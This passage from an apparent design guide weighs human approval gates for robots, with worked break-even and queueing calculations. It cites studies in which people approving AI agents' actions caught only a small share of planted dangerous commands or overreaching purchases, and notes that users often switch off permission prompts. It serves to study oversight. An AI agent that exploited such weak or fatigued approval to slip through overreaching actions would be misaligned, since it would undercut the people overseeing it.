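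That is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's trial. More than a third of the requests to Yan's participants contained a wrong action, while Anthropic's testers received one in a whole session. Yan's participants had also judged eight example actions beforehand, and they finished after 18 requests. The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but a working robot's error rate would be closer to the one in Anthropic's trial. A demonstration with many faults would therefore probably overstate the share of errors an approver catches in daily work.

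Asking less often did not help in Yan's study. Another group set rules that allowed each type of action, required approval for it or prohibited it. They received an average of 10.9 approval requests instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 that went through. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected. A designer can't assume that sending fewer requests will make people pay more attention to each one.

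The automatic reviewer in the same study blocked about 54%, slightly fewer than the people who approved each action. That is far below the 89% in Anthropic's trial, probably because the tasks differ. A program can often recognise a destructive command from its text, but it has to infer whether a purchase goes beyond what someone wanted. A robot's interlocks have the same limitation in checking whether a wire belongs to the right customer.

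People are also poor judges of how well they check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw a coding agent whose work contained defects that caused no visible failure. They ran tests and inspected the output, but did not obtain the evidence that would have exposed the defects, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, but their success at finding defects varied widely. An operator's confidence in a step is therefore little evidence that the step is right.

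A better-looking display can even widen that gap. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. The researchers built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. Timing operators and asking whether they like a new approval screen is therefore not enough to show that it makes them more accurate.

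### Pilots who approve what the aircraft will do

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call approval "management by consent" and a veto "management by exception". Some of their most relevant experiments come from aviation, because pilots are trained and routinely accept or refuse what automated systems propose.

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents each. During each descent, air traffic control sent instructions, and the pilots had to decide whether to let the aircraft's systems carry them out. Every descent contained a different conflict that should have made the pilot refuse or intervene. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and let the machine continue.

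The kind of conflict made a large difference to how often pilots noticed it. Olson and Sarter distinguish two kinds in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999). In a goal conflict, the instruction is wrong, such as an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is fine but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot does not expect or want. Pilots in the 2001 experiment were particularly poor at noticing implementation conflicts, and missed them most often when the automation did more than they expected.

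Suppose an operator approves the cleaning of a bare section of wire, but the robot's plan also includes loosening an old clamp that is in the way. The operator checks only the cleaning, which looks right. Olson and Sarter attribute the pilots' errors to poor feedback from the system and difficulty predicting what it would do. A photograph of the wire would not solve that problem, because it shows only the present state, and the operator would still have to imagine the next one.

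Convenience can make errors harder to notice. Olson's *Risks of Cockpit Automation* describes a 1999 simulator study in which one version of the cockpit automatically loaded instructions from air traffic control. Pilots who used it knew less about the state of the aircraft and were less likely to spot an order to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they reacted late or looked for the wrong fault, for example by trying to repair an autopilot that was working correctly. The work that automatic loading spared them had apparently helped them keep track of their altitude.

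Approvers may miss wrong steps even when they distrust the machine. In *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that poor detection went with high trust in air traffic control, but also with low trust in the automated systems. Telling operators to be suspicious of the robot may therefore do little good, particularly if they never question the work order behind its proposal.

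In *Automation management strategies pilot preferences and operational experiences*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, most favoured approval over a veto or full automation, mainly because it kept them in control. Their preference shifted towards a veto when time was short, workload was high or the task mattered less. Using a veto calls for caution when time is short or workload is high. Approvers already miss more errors when they are hurried, and a veto also lets a step go ahead when nobody has had time to look at it.

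### Approval against veto with several drones

In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared approval with a veto in a study of operators who supervised up to four simulated drones. According to *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007), operators with approval performed best, trusted the system most and had the best situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next.

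That result did not hold up consistently. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, report that a later study by Ruff's group found no difference, and their own experiment went the other way. They gave 12 people four simulated drones that had to strike targets on a schedule. Each person used one of four versions of the software:

- **Manual:** a text table of the schedule.
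- **Passive:** the schedule as a coloured timeline.
- **Active:** the timeline with warnings about busy periods and suggestions for moving a deadline.
- **Super-active:** automatic arming and firing, with up to 30 seconds for the operator to veto each action.

Under light workload, people performed about equally with each version. Under heavy workload, those who received suggested schedule changes did worst. They kept requesting later deadlines to avoid busy periods that might never have come, and neglected what was happening at the time. This version is not a good test of an approval gate, although Cummings and Mitchell treat it as the closest to approval, because the software suggested changes to a schedule while the operators armed and fired the weapons themselves. Each version was also tested with only three people.

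The same experiment gives a rough measure of missed errors. Headquarters sometimes removed a target from the list, and the operator had to notice the message and stop the attack. Workload clearly mattered, as operators destroyed seven wrong targets when it was heavy and one when it was light. People with the veto and people working manually made more of these mistakes than people with the timeline or suggestions. These differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment cannot settle whether approval catches more errors than a veto.

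Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a 2006 project in which combat drones proposed plans for an operator to accept, reject or replace. Operators got used to accepting the "usually correct proposals" automatically, and the drones struck more objects that were not targets under higher automation. Their review also covers the US Army's Patriot missile system, whose operators in the Iraq war had about 15 seconds to veto an attack the computer had chosen. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Requiring the operators' approval would have prevented the system from firing because time had run out, but it might not have saved the aircraft, since the displays were confusing and often wrong and the operators lacked training.

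Proper checking takes time. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, found that operators took longer to plan drone routes with a highly automated aid because they stopped to verify its imperfect suggestions. In another experiment, operators assigned tasks to drones and then chose routes. They were faster when both jobs had a similar level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. The same happened in a follow-up with a heavier workload, apparently because operators lost track of what the software was doing for them. A robot that needs approval for only some steps could cause similar confusion unless the operator can easily tell which ones.

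### Robot studies that stop short of a catch rate

Recent robot experiments, including the bolting and battery trials, have put people in the approver's position without counting the errors they let through.

In *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (2025), a robot was supposed to clean a whole tray, but its plan covered only the top part. Ten people, four of them with no experience of programming robots, corrected the plan by typing requests and rated whether each new version matched what they had asked for. The researchers had told them that the plan needed to cover the entire surface, so the experiment tested whether people can fix a known fault, not whether they can find one, as an approver must.

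In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026), a remote operator helped a robot collect rubbish by picking up a bottle it had dropped and a piece of crumpled paper its vision software had failed to detect. The robot made more progress with this help than with full autonomy, but the operator also made two robots collide while returning one of them to its starting posture.

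The robot had not detected the crumpled paper, so it could not propose to pick it up, and an approver would never have received a request to judge. At any approval gate, an approver can stop a wrong action but will not notice a missing one unless they compare the whole plan with the job.

### How people perform when the automation fails

An approver who refuses a step may have to do that step by hand. A meta-analysis published in 2014 combined 18 experiments on how the amount of automation affects people in normal operation and after a breakdown. In that analysis, a system was more automated if it took over more of a function, or took over later functions such as choosing and carrying out actions.

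The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by amount of automation and by results, then measured how well the rankings agreed. A score of +1 means that the result always rose with more automation, 0 means no consistent relationship, and −1 means that it always fell. Averaged over the experiments, the scores were:

| Result | Experiments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
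| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally helped while it worked and hurt when it failed. Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the scores measure only how consistent the direction of the effects was.

The trade-off looked sharpest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that made this change, the score was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. A robot with approval gates also chooses actions, since it decides on each step before asking for approval. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is a weak basis for design.

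In one of the 18 experiments, Li, Wickens and colleagues had people control a simulated robot arm in normal and abnormal situations, with different kinds of automation. Of the 18, this experiment showed most strongly that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but left people knowing less about what was going on. That is a reason to worry about an operator who spends the day approving an arm's movements and then has to steer it.

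In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning dispute that such findings apply to complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and in one of those, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. Across the four, more automation improved routine performance for airline pilots, worsened it for the military personnel and made no difference in the other two. None of the three that measured situation awareness found an effect.

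The critique also cites an experiment by the same researchers, in which licensed nuclear operators worked in a full-scale control-room simulator with four levels of automated procedures. Routine performance and workload did not change consistently with automation, and situation awareness improved. The critique listed the experiment as still in preparation, so readers could not examine the method. The researchers accept that the general pattern may predict behaviour in simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours.

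Their objection weakens the general claim but doesn't show that professionals cope well with failures. Only one of their five examples, the one with air traffic controllers, measured what happened when people had to take over after a breakdown, and it found no effect. Loss of manual skill is still a plausible risk for operators of power-line or maintenance robots.

### How much protection to credit to a person

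Engineers who assess hazardous plants, such as refineries, need to put a number on human protection. In process safety, they commonly credit a person's response to an alarm with at most a tenfold cut in risk. For an approver, the cut in the number of wrong steps that get through follows from the catch rate $c$:

$$\text{reduction factor} = \frac{1}{1-c}$$

An approver must catch 90% of wrong steps to cut the number carried out tenfold. The approvers in Yan's study caught 60%, which would cut the number by a factor of about 2.5. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%, which would cut it by a factor of about 1.16, so roughly 86 of every 100 dangerous commands would still run.

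An approver also has a harder task than someone responding to an alarm. An alarm signals that something is wrong, and a trained operator should know what to do next. An approval request usually looks the same whether the proposed step is right or wrong. A tenfold reduction is therefore a generous assumption for an untested approval gate.

A second checker helps only with errors that the first missed, and these tend to be the difficult ones. If each checker missed 10% of errors and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 1%. But if the second missed half of the errors that got past the first, 5% would get through. Two people who look at the same misleading camera picture will often make the same mistake, and each may relax because the other is checking.

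Anthropic's trial allows a calculation of this overlap, with the automatic check as one reviewer and the tester as the other:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 13.6% of all the dangerous commands, but only 6 of the 116 (about 5%) that the check had allowed. If their errors had been unrelated to the check's, they would have been expected to refuse about 16. Using the testers as well as the check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers had reviewed the commands first, the check would have blocked 800 of the 910 dangerous commands they approved.

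A second reviewer helps more when they have different information, as the Perseverance engineers did with their ground photographs. On a power line, a colleague who can see the wire directly would probably add more than another person watching the operator's screen.

### Catch rates by setting

| Setting | Errors caught | Conditions that probably affected the result |
|---|---|---|
| Testers approving a coding agent's commands (Anthropic) | 13.6% overall, from about 17% early to 5% after 50 requests | Lower: many requests, rare errors and no personal stake |
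| Automatic check on the same commands (Anthropic) | 89% | Higher: clearly dangerous commands and no fatigue |
| People approving every action of an everyday agent (Yan) | About 60% | Higher: frequent errors, practice examples and a short session |
| People who first set standing rules for the same agent (Yan) | About 40% | Lower: possibly a sense that the rules already protected them |
| Automatic reviewer for the same agent (Yan) | About 54% | Lower: errors that depended on what the user had wanted |
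| Pilots approving automated actions (Olson and Sarter) | Conflicts often missed | Lower: time pressure, poor feedback and automation that did more than expected |
| Operators of four simulated drones (Cummings and Mitchell) | Seven wrong targets destroyed under heavy workload, one under light | Lower: heavy workload |
| Operators approving a robot's steps in maintenance or field work | Not measured | Possibly higher: visible movements and personal risk. Possibly lower: rare errors and similar-looking parts |

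## Work out which steps are worth a pause

Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how much a mistake would cost as well as how many the approver catches. Waiting for someone who catches only 17% of wrong steps can be worthwhile if each mistake would cost $50,000, but even someone who catches them all can be a waste of time if each would cost $20. You can decide whether most steps are worth a pause by answering five questions, and use a short calculation for the rest.

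### Five questions about each step

1. Can the robot undo it?
2. How bad is the worst outcome?
3. Can the approver see the error before the step begins?
4. Does the approver have time to decide?
5. Is it safe for the robot to wait?

A step that the robot can easily undo rarely needs a person's approval. If the gripper closes beside the wire instead of around it, the robot can open the gripper and try again, but it can't put insulation back on a stripped wire. Even a permanent effect doesn't justify a pause if it's harmless, like a scratch on a clamp.

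The approver must be able to see what is wrong, and a person can miss even a visible error. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus, which had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator.

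Investigators have not yet explained why the person gave the wrong answer. But the car was right to stop, and it broke the law only after asking that person. Waymo and six other companies had assured a US senator that their vehicles ignore unsafe advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites the incident as a reason to doubt that assurance. A designer shouldn't count on the robot to catch the approver's mistakes.

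Approving a step does not protect against a hazard that appears after the step has begun and develops faster than a person can react. At the speed and clearance that the Chinese draft for 400-volt robots allows, the tip of the arm can reach a neighbouring live wire in half a second. If a gust pushes the wire towards the arm halfway through a movement, an operator who approved the movement ten seconds earlier could not have foreseen this and has no time to respond. Only an automatic interlock is fast enough. Robotaxi companies also do not rely on their remote staff to respond to such hazards. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and the six other companies described their remote assistance in letters to the senator. Waymo explains in its letter that its assistants take seconds to answer and are not there to prevent collisions.

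Stopping for approval can also do harm. If a robot lifts an old switch off its bracket and then waits for permission to lower it, the load hangs in the wind, perhaps above a worker, until the approver answers. The robot should ask before the lift, and the approval should cover everything until the load is down. Aurora sensibly requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody answers a request, for whatever reason, for instance by pulling off the freeway. A robot should not have to request approval at a point where it can't stay safe without an answer.

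In the lead connection from earlier, the five questions leave three steps that deserve a gate:

| Step | If it goes wrong | What the approver can check | Waiting before it | Gate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Move the arms to the chosen spot | The arms approach the wrong wire | The marked spot against the work order | Safe, with the arms clear of the line | Yes |
| 5. Strip the insulation | The robot cuts in the wrong place for good | The position of the blade | Probably safe, with the wire held steady | Yes |
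| 10. Place the clamp | The lead becomes live from the wrong wire | Which lead and which wire | Safe while the clamp is clear of the wire | Yes |
| 11. Tighten the clamp screw | The joint is loose or damaged | Very little, as torque doesn't show in a picture | Unsafe, with a loose clamp on a live wire | No, use a torque limit |
| The other eight | The robot repeats the step | Varies | Mostly safe | No |

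The approval before step 10 should also cover step 11, so that the robot doesn't stop between them.

Engineers already ask some of these questions when they assess a machine. ISO 12100, the international standard for that work, has them consider how severe the harm could be and whether people could avoid it. Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022) explains that whether people can avoid harm depends on how quickly it develops, how skilled they are, and whether they know about the risk. IEC 62061, a related standard for control systems, scores both factors. Aalto University's *Risk Estimation using IEC 62061* gives a severity score of 4 for death or the loss of a hand, and 1 for an injury that needs only first aid. The avoidability score is 5 if people cannot avoid the hazard and 1 if they probably will.

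These scores concern the person exposed to the hazard, who may not be the approver. They are still useful because if a worker beside the arm has no time to move away, a remote operator has no time to intervene either. A designer can therefore take severity and speed from an existing assessment, but must also assess whether the approver can see the error and whether the robot can wait. The designer may also need to consider damage to equipment, which ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of ISO 12100, leaves out.

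### The break-even test

For the remaining doubtful steps, compare what a gate saves with what it costs. Without a gate, the average loss from a step is the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the cost of the mistake. A gate removes the share of that loss that the approver catches. In return, every pause costs something, and the approver will sometimes refuse a correct step. The gate pays if

$$p\,d\,L > c + (1-p)\,f\,r$$

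where

- *p* is the chance that the proposed step is wrong
- *d* is the catch rate
- *L* is the loss if a wrong step goes ahead
- *c* is the cost of one pause
- *f* is the false-rejection rate, the share of correct steps that the approver refuses
- *r* is the cost of one such refusal.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) uses expected values to decide whether a person or a machine should detect a failure. The method also weighs missed failures and false alarms by how serious their consequences are and how common failures are.

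These numbers for the lead connection are illustrative. Each of the three critical steps is wrong once in 500 times, and a mistake costs $50,000. Each of the nine minor steps is wrong once in 100 times, and a mistake costs $20 to fix. A pause lasts 20 seconds and costs $2, based on a combined rate of $360 an hour for the crew, truck and robot. The approver never refuses a correct step.

For the catch rate, the example borrows the 17% from early in the sessions of Anthropic's trial. With gates on the critical steps only, the average gain per job is

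$$3 \times (0.002 \times 0.17 \times 50{,}000 - 2) = 3 \times 15 = 45\ \text{dollars}$$

Now put a gate before all twelve steps, and suppose that the catch rate falls to 5% late in the shift, as it did in the trial after 50 requests:

$$3 \times (0.002 \times 0.05 \times 50{,}000 - 2) + 9 \times (0.01 \times 0.05 \times 20 - 2) \approx 9 - 18 = -9\ \text{dollars}$$

The result is $54 worse. Of that, $18 comes from the nine extra pauses and $36 from the three critical steps, where a tired approver misses errors that a fresh one would have caught.

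The extra gates may not be what tires the approver. In Yan's study, people who received fewer requests did not catch more. The next table therefore keeps the catch rate at 17% for both designs, unless otherwise noted, and varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Gain per job, three gates | Gain per job, twelve gates |
|---|---|---|
| As above, with 17% caught | $45 | $27 |
| 5% caught | $9 | −$9 |
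| 60% caught, as in Yan's study | $174 | $157 |
| Each pause costs $10 | $21 | −$69 |
| Critical errors are ten times rarer | −$1 | −$19 |
| The approver refuses 2% of correct steps, at $100 each | $39 | $3 |

Three gates do better than twelve in every row. A pause on a minor step costs $2 and would save only 20 cents even with a perfect approver, so better attention could not justify it. The critical gates are worth their cost at any catch rate above 2%, and stop being worth it mainly when the robot becomes much more reliable.

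False rejections, the last term in the formula, can wipe out the whole gain. If each one costs $200, for instance because the crew has to reposition the truck, this happens when operators refuse 7.5% of correct critical steps. Telling operators to refuse whenever they have any doubt could easily lead to that rate.

A correct refusal also costs money, because the robot has to plan again. The formula leaves out this cost, which hardly matters when the refusal prevents a $50,000 error. But if the refusal costs $100 and the error would have cost $20, it would have been better to allow the error.

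The formula can also credit the approver with errors that another safeguard would have stopped anyway. Suppose that an interlock on the power line blocked 89% of wrong critical steps and the approver caught 5% of the rest, like the automatic check and the testers in Anthropic's trial. The interlock would save $89 per critical step. The chance of a wrong step reaching the approver would drop from 0.002 to 0.00022, and the gate would save

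$$0.00022 \times 0.05 \times 50{,}000 = 0.55\ \text{dollars}$$

for a pause that costs $2. A designer should therefore work out the interlocks first and then test the gate against whatever errors remain.

### When a wrong step could kill someone

A job can pass the test and still be unsafe. In 10,000 jobs with the numbers above, the robot would propose about 60 wrong critical steps. The approver would stop about 10, and the robot would carry out the other 50. The utility can insure against a loss of money, but if some of those 50 steps could electrocute a worker, an average gain of $45 a job is irrelevant.

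If a life is given a dollar value, the loss is so large that almost any gate is worth its cost, however inattentive the approver. With a loss of $10 million, a gate with a 17% catch rate is worth its cost even if the step goes wrong only once in 850,000 times. This calculation can show that a weak check is better than none, but the designer also needs to know whether a stronger protection is possible.

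Averages also don't show who bears the loss. The utility pays for the pauses, while the worker on the platform risks injury. A rule that drops an approval step because the step costs $2 more than it saves would be hard to defend to that worker.

For steps that could kill someone, it makes more sense to start with the usual order of safety measures, which puts design changes first. Plant Services' *Robotics safety gets an upgrade* (2016) describes that order as part of an earlier American method for assessing industrial robots. On the power line, a utility could switch off the line, cover the neighbouring wires or keep people away from the arm. A gate is then added to these measures, and the money test is useful only for deciding whether the gate is worth the time.

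### How many robots one approver can serve

A remote approver can use the time between one robot's gates to serve others. Let each robot work alone for a time $T_w$ between gates, and let each approval take $T_a$ of the person's time. One cycle of work and approval lasts $T_w + T_a$, and the robot needs the person for $T_a$ of it. The fan-out is therefore at most

$$\frac{T_w + T_a}{T_a} = \frac{T_w}{T_a} + 1$$

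Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, published an early version of this formula and a way to measure its terms.

Removing unnecessary approval gates lets one person serve more robots. If each robot works for 120 seconds between gates and an approval takes 20 seconds, one person can serve up to 120/20 + 1 = 7 robots. With only 20 seconds between gates, the limit is 2. If each of the twelve steps takes 20 seconds, going from twelve gates to three lengthens the average stretch of work from 20 seconds to 80 and raises the limit from 2 robots to 5.

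To reach the limit of seven, the robots would have to take turns perfectly, each asking just as the person finished with the last. In practice two will ask at once while at other times nobody asks. A standard queueing model, originally for mechanics who look after several machines, shows the effect. It assumes that working and approval times vary randomly around their averages. With *N* robots, the share of time the approver is busy, *U*, and the average wait before the approver turns to a request, *W*, are

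$$U = 1 - \left[\sum_{k=0}^{N} \frac{N!}{(N-k)!}\left(\frac{T_a}{T_w}\right)^{k}\right]^{-1} \qquad W = \frac{N\,T_a}{U} - (T_w + T_a)$$

For 120 seconds of work and 20 seconds per approval:

| Robots | Approver busy | Average wait | Equivalent number of robots that never queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 11 seconds | 3.7 |
| 5 | 64% | 16 seconds | 4.5 |
| 7 | 81% | 32 seconds | 5.7 |
| 10 | 96% | 69 seconds | 6.7 |

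With seven robots, each request waits 32 seconds on average, even though the approver is idle almost a fifth of the time. The break-even test should also include this wait, which lengthens the pause to 52 seconds and raises its cost to $5.20 at the earlier rate. A critical gate with a 5% catch rate saves $5, so it no longer breaks even.

Operators' performance also suffers well before they are busy all the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. By that measure, five robots is a more realistic number here than seven.

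Cummings and Mitchell also timed the delays in their small experiment with four simulated drones. Drones waited 35 seconds on average while the operator finished with another drone, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't realised they needed attention. Including these delays cut the predicted number of drones one operator could control by 36% to 67%, depending on the software, with the smallest cut for the version with a veto. An approval request alerts the operator, so unnoticed delays should be shorter when a robot asks for approval, and the loss of capacity probably smaller.

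When one person handles several machines, waiting times grow faster than the number of machines. Saephan and Sadler (2025), in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, used recordings of pilots making radio calls for the simulated air taxis they managed, at about 14 seconds per call. They then simulated 30 minutes of traffic 1,000 times for each fleet size. Calls waited an average of 6 seconds with 4 aircraft, 17 seconds with 8, and 56 seconds with 12, although the pilot with 12 aircraft was busy only 80% of the time. In one 12-aircraft run, the pilot would have had to talk for eleven and a half minutes without a break. These figures assume that a pilot can switch between aircraft instantly, so real waits would be longer.

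An aircraft keeps flying while its request waits, and it may soon need to make another. A robot that stops for approval makes no new requests until it gets an answer, which keeps the queue shorter, but it does nothing in the meantime.

Exceeding the fan-out limit can still be reasonable if waiting does little harm. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found that the largest useful team is always at least as large as the simple formula predicts, because extra robots can get more done even if some of them wait. The queueing model also shows a gain, though going from seven robots to ten adds only the work of one. That gain may justify the waiting for robots that survey a field, but it would not for robots parked under live lines with a crew beside each of them.

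The order in which the operator answers requests also matters. In the same paper's simulations, robots surveyed an area much faster under a smarter scheduling rule than under first come, first served. In an experiment in *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, operators did worse when the screen showed one request at a time, in order of arrival, than when it showed the whole queue.

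### Times from working fleets

Warehouse robots with software from Plus One Robotics pick 25 or more parcels a minute and request help from a remote person when their confidence falls below a threshold. The company's chief executive told Robotics 24/7 that each intervention usually takes about six seconds and is unlikely to get much shorter. At 25 picks a minute, each pick takes 2.4 seconds, so adding a six-second approval to every pick would slow the robot to about 7 picks a minute, and each person could serve only one robot. If one pick in 100 needed help, a robot would work for 240 seconds between requests, and one person could serve up to 240/6 + 1 = 41 robots.

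Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, disclosed more about its remote assistance than most companies. In 2023 its cars started a session with a remote assistant every four to five miles, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*. Assistants answered more than 98% of sessions within 3 seconds, the same report says, and many sessions were quick requests to confirm the car could proceed. Sessions took up 2% to 4% of driving time, which by the formula would allow 25 to 50 cars per assistant. The Truth About Cars' *Shocker* reports that Cruise employed one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. At that ratio, assistants would have been busy 30% to 80% of the time, with enough spare time to absorb queues in all but the worst case.

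Cruise's cars often requested help before it was certain that they needed it, and many resolved the problem before anyone looked. A robot with approval gates can't proceed without an answer, but it can send its request early. If the power-line robot sends its proposed clamp position while it is still changing tools, the approver can study it while the robot finishes. This shortens the pause, provided that nothing moves between the approval and the step.

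In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The median one-way signal delay was 150 milliseconds between a car and an American centre, and 250 milliseconds for a centre abroad, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Even the slower connection adds only half a second to an exchange that takes several seconds, so the person's thinking time delays an approval far more than distance does.

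Outsiders can't properly work out how many robots one person can supervise in these newer fleets, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often people intervene.

### When every robot asks at once

Queueing formulas usually assume that requests are independent, but a single event can trigger many at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came in a spike that the staff could not clear. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that cars waiting for answers made congestion worse in streets that were already jammed.

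Waymo had introduced these confirmations out of caution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. After the larger outage, it began giving its cars information about outages so that they could cross more decisively. A pause had done little harm on ordinary days, but did much more on the day when the cars requested confirmation most often. A designer who used the average harm from a pause in the break-even test would miss this increase.

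Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software (Fortune, 2025). Stopped cars also blocked other stopped cars, according to a Stanford CIS commentary, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, and warns that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze during an earthquake, flood or fire.

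Power-line robots would face the same problem after a storm, when a utility needs all of them and damaged lines make every proposal doubtful. If seven robots request approval at once and each approval takes 20 seconds, the last robot waits two minutes for its turn. Waits that long also pressure the approver to answer faster when the proposals need more care.

Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can call in more people or reduce the number of available cars. A utility could similarly limit how many robots work at once. It should base that limit on the rate of requests during a storm, because a limit based on an ordinary day would leave robots waiting on live lines.

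## Choose between approving steps, approving plans and asking when unsure

After identifying which steps need a person's attention, a designer chooses how that person will oversee the robot. The person can approve every step, approve only the critical ones, approve the whole plan, hold a veto, answer when the robot is unsure, or set operating limits within which the robot acts without approval. Most jobs need a mixture because they combine dangerous steps, such as stripping a live wire, with routine ones, such as changing tools and taking photographs.

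### Every step or only the critical ones

Step approval works best for a job that nobody has done with the robot before. The operator sees the real result of each step before judging the next, and engineers can learn from the operator's refusals where the software goes wrong. Step approval also suits slow, one-off work in which the result of each step determines what the next should be, such as opening a corroded valve in a radioactive area.

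When step-by-step approval fails, it is usually because people stop reading the requests or switch them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests off. Many users have also written standing rules that let the agent run any Python program, which in practice permits almost anything. The crew of a power-line robot may have no button for turning off requests, but a manager who wants faster jobs can ask the supplier to add one.

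Putting gates only on critical steps avoids most of that burden. This suits jobs that the crew repeats often enough to know how common and expensive each error is, since the break-even formula uses those numbers. The main risk is that an error starts at a step without a gate. In the lead connection, the robot picks up the lead at step 9 without asking, and the next gate comes just before the robot places the clamp at step 10. If the screen then shows only the clamp and the wire, the operator can't tell whether the robot picked up the wrong lead. Each gate therefore has to show the results of the steps that led up to it.

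### One approval for the whole plan

Seeing the whole plan lets the operator notice a missing step, such as the voltage test on the bare wire, that approving one step at a time would not reveal. Plan approval suits robots that are too far away to ask for approval often, such as those on Mars, and jobs where the operator can see everything that matters before work begins.

People do push back more on plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they receive but only 3% of single permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they scrutinise plans more. That may be true, but the figures could look the same if users checked both equally well. A plan contains many steps, and one bad step is enough to reject it. If users objected to each step independently 3% of the time, they would reject a plan of 16 steps with a probability of

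$$1 - 0.97^{16} \approx 0.39$$

Users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, rather than because they found an error. To find out whether people check plans better than single commands, Anthropic would have to plant errors in plans, as it did with single commands in its trial with 1,053 testers.

An operator can only judge a plan that contains enough detail. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a framework for laboratories where AI plans experiments and robots carry them out, describes a system called Osprey that requires a person's approval before any hardware moves. Osprey's plans include the dependencies between steps, the resources they need, and safety assessments with a measure of confidence. For the lead connection, such a plan would show that the clamp's position depends on where the cameras located the wire, so an operator who doubts the wire's location would know to doubt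 the clamp's position too.

### When the scene changes after the approval

A plan that was right when the operator approved it can become wrong during the job, for instance because the wind has moved the wires or stripping has exposed corroded metal. An operator who approves each step can look for such changes before the next one, but if the operator approves only the plan, the robot may finish the whole job using outdated information.

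*Safe-SDL* proposes a sequence of checks to deal with such changes. The system records the requested action, reserves the equipment and stores the current sensor readings. It then simulates the action and tests the simulated result against the safety limits. If the action passes, the robot carries it out. During the action, the system compares the sensor readings with the prediction and aborts if they differ too much. Finally, the system confirms that the actual result matches the request.

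A power-line robot could use similar comparisons to decide when an approval has expired. It would store the scene that the operator approved and compare the current scene with it before each contact with the wire. Choosing how much change to tolerate is difficult. The Chinese draft for 400-volt lines requires a bare section more than 2 cm longer than the clamp, so a centred clamp may have little more than 1 cm to spare on each side. If the wire moved 3 cm along its length and the robot used the old coordinates, the clamp could end up on the insulation.

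However, the robot can correct for that movement by tracking the wire. If every gust cancelled the approval, the operator would be back to approving each step. It makes more sense for an approval to expire when something the operator judged has changed, such as which wire the robot is tracking or whether the metal is sound. This works only for changes the robot can detect. A laser scanner that follows the wire can't detect that the control room has switched a neighbouring circuit back on.

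### A veto after ten seconds

*Plan or not* (2014) tested a form of veto in a simulated search of an office building after a disaster. Nineteen volunteers each worked with a humanoid robot for 20 minutes. They had to report the casualties in as many of 16 rooms as possible while also solving visual puzzles. After one minute, the volunteers, but not the robot, received information about blocked doors.

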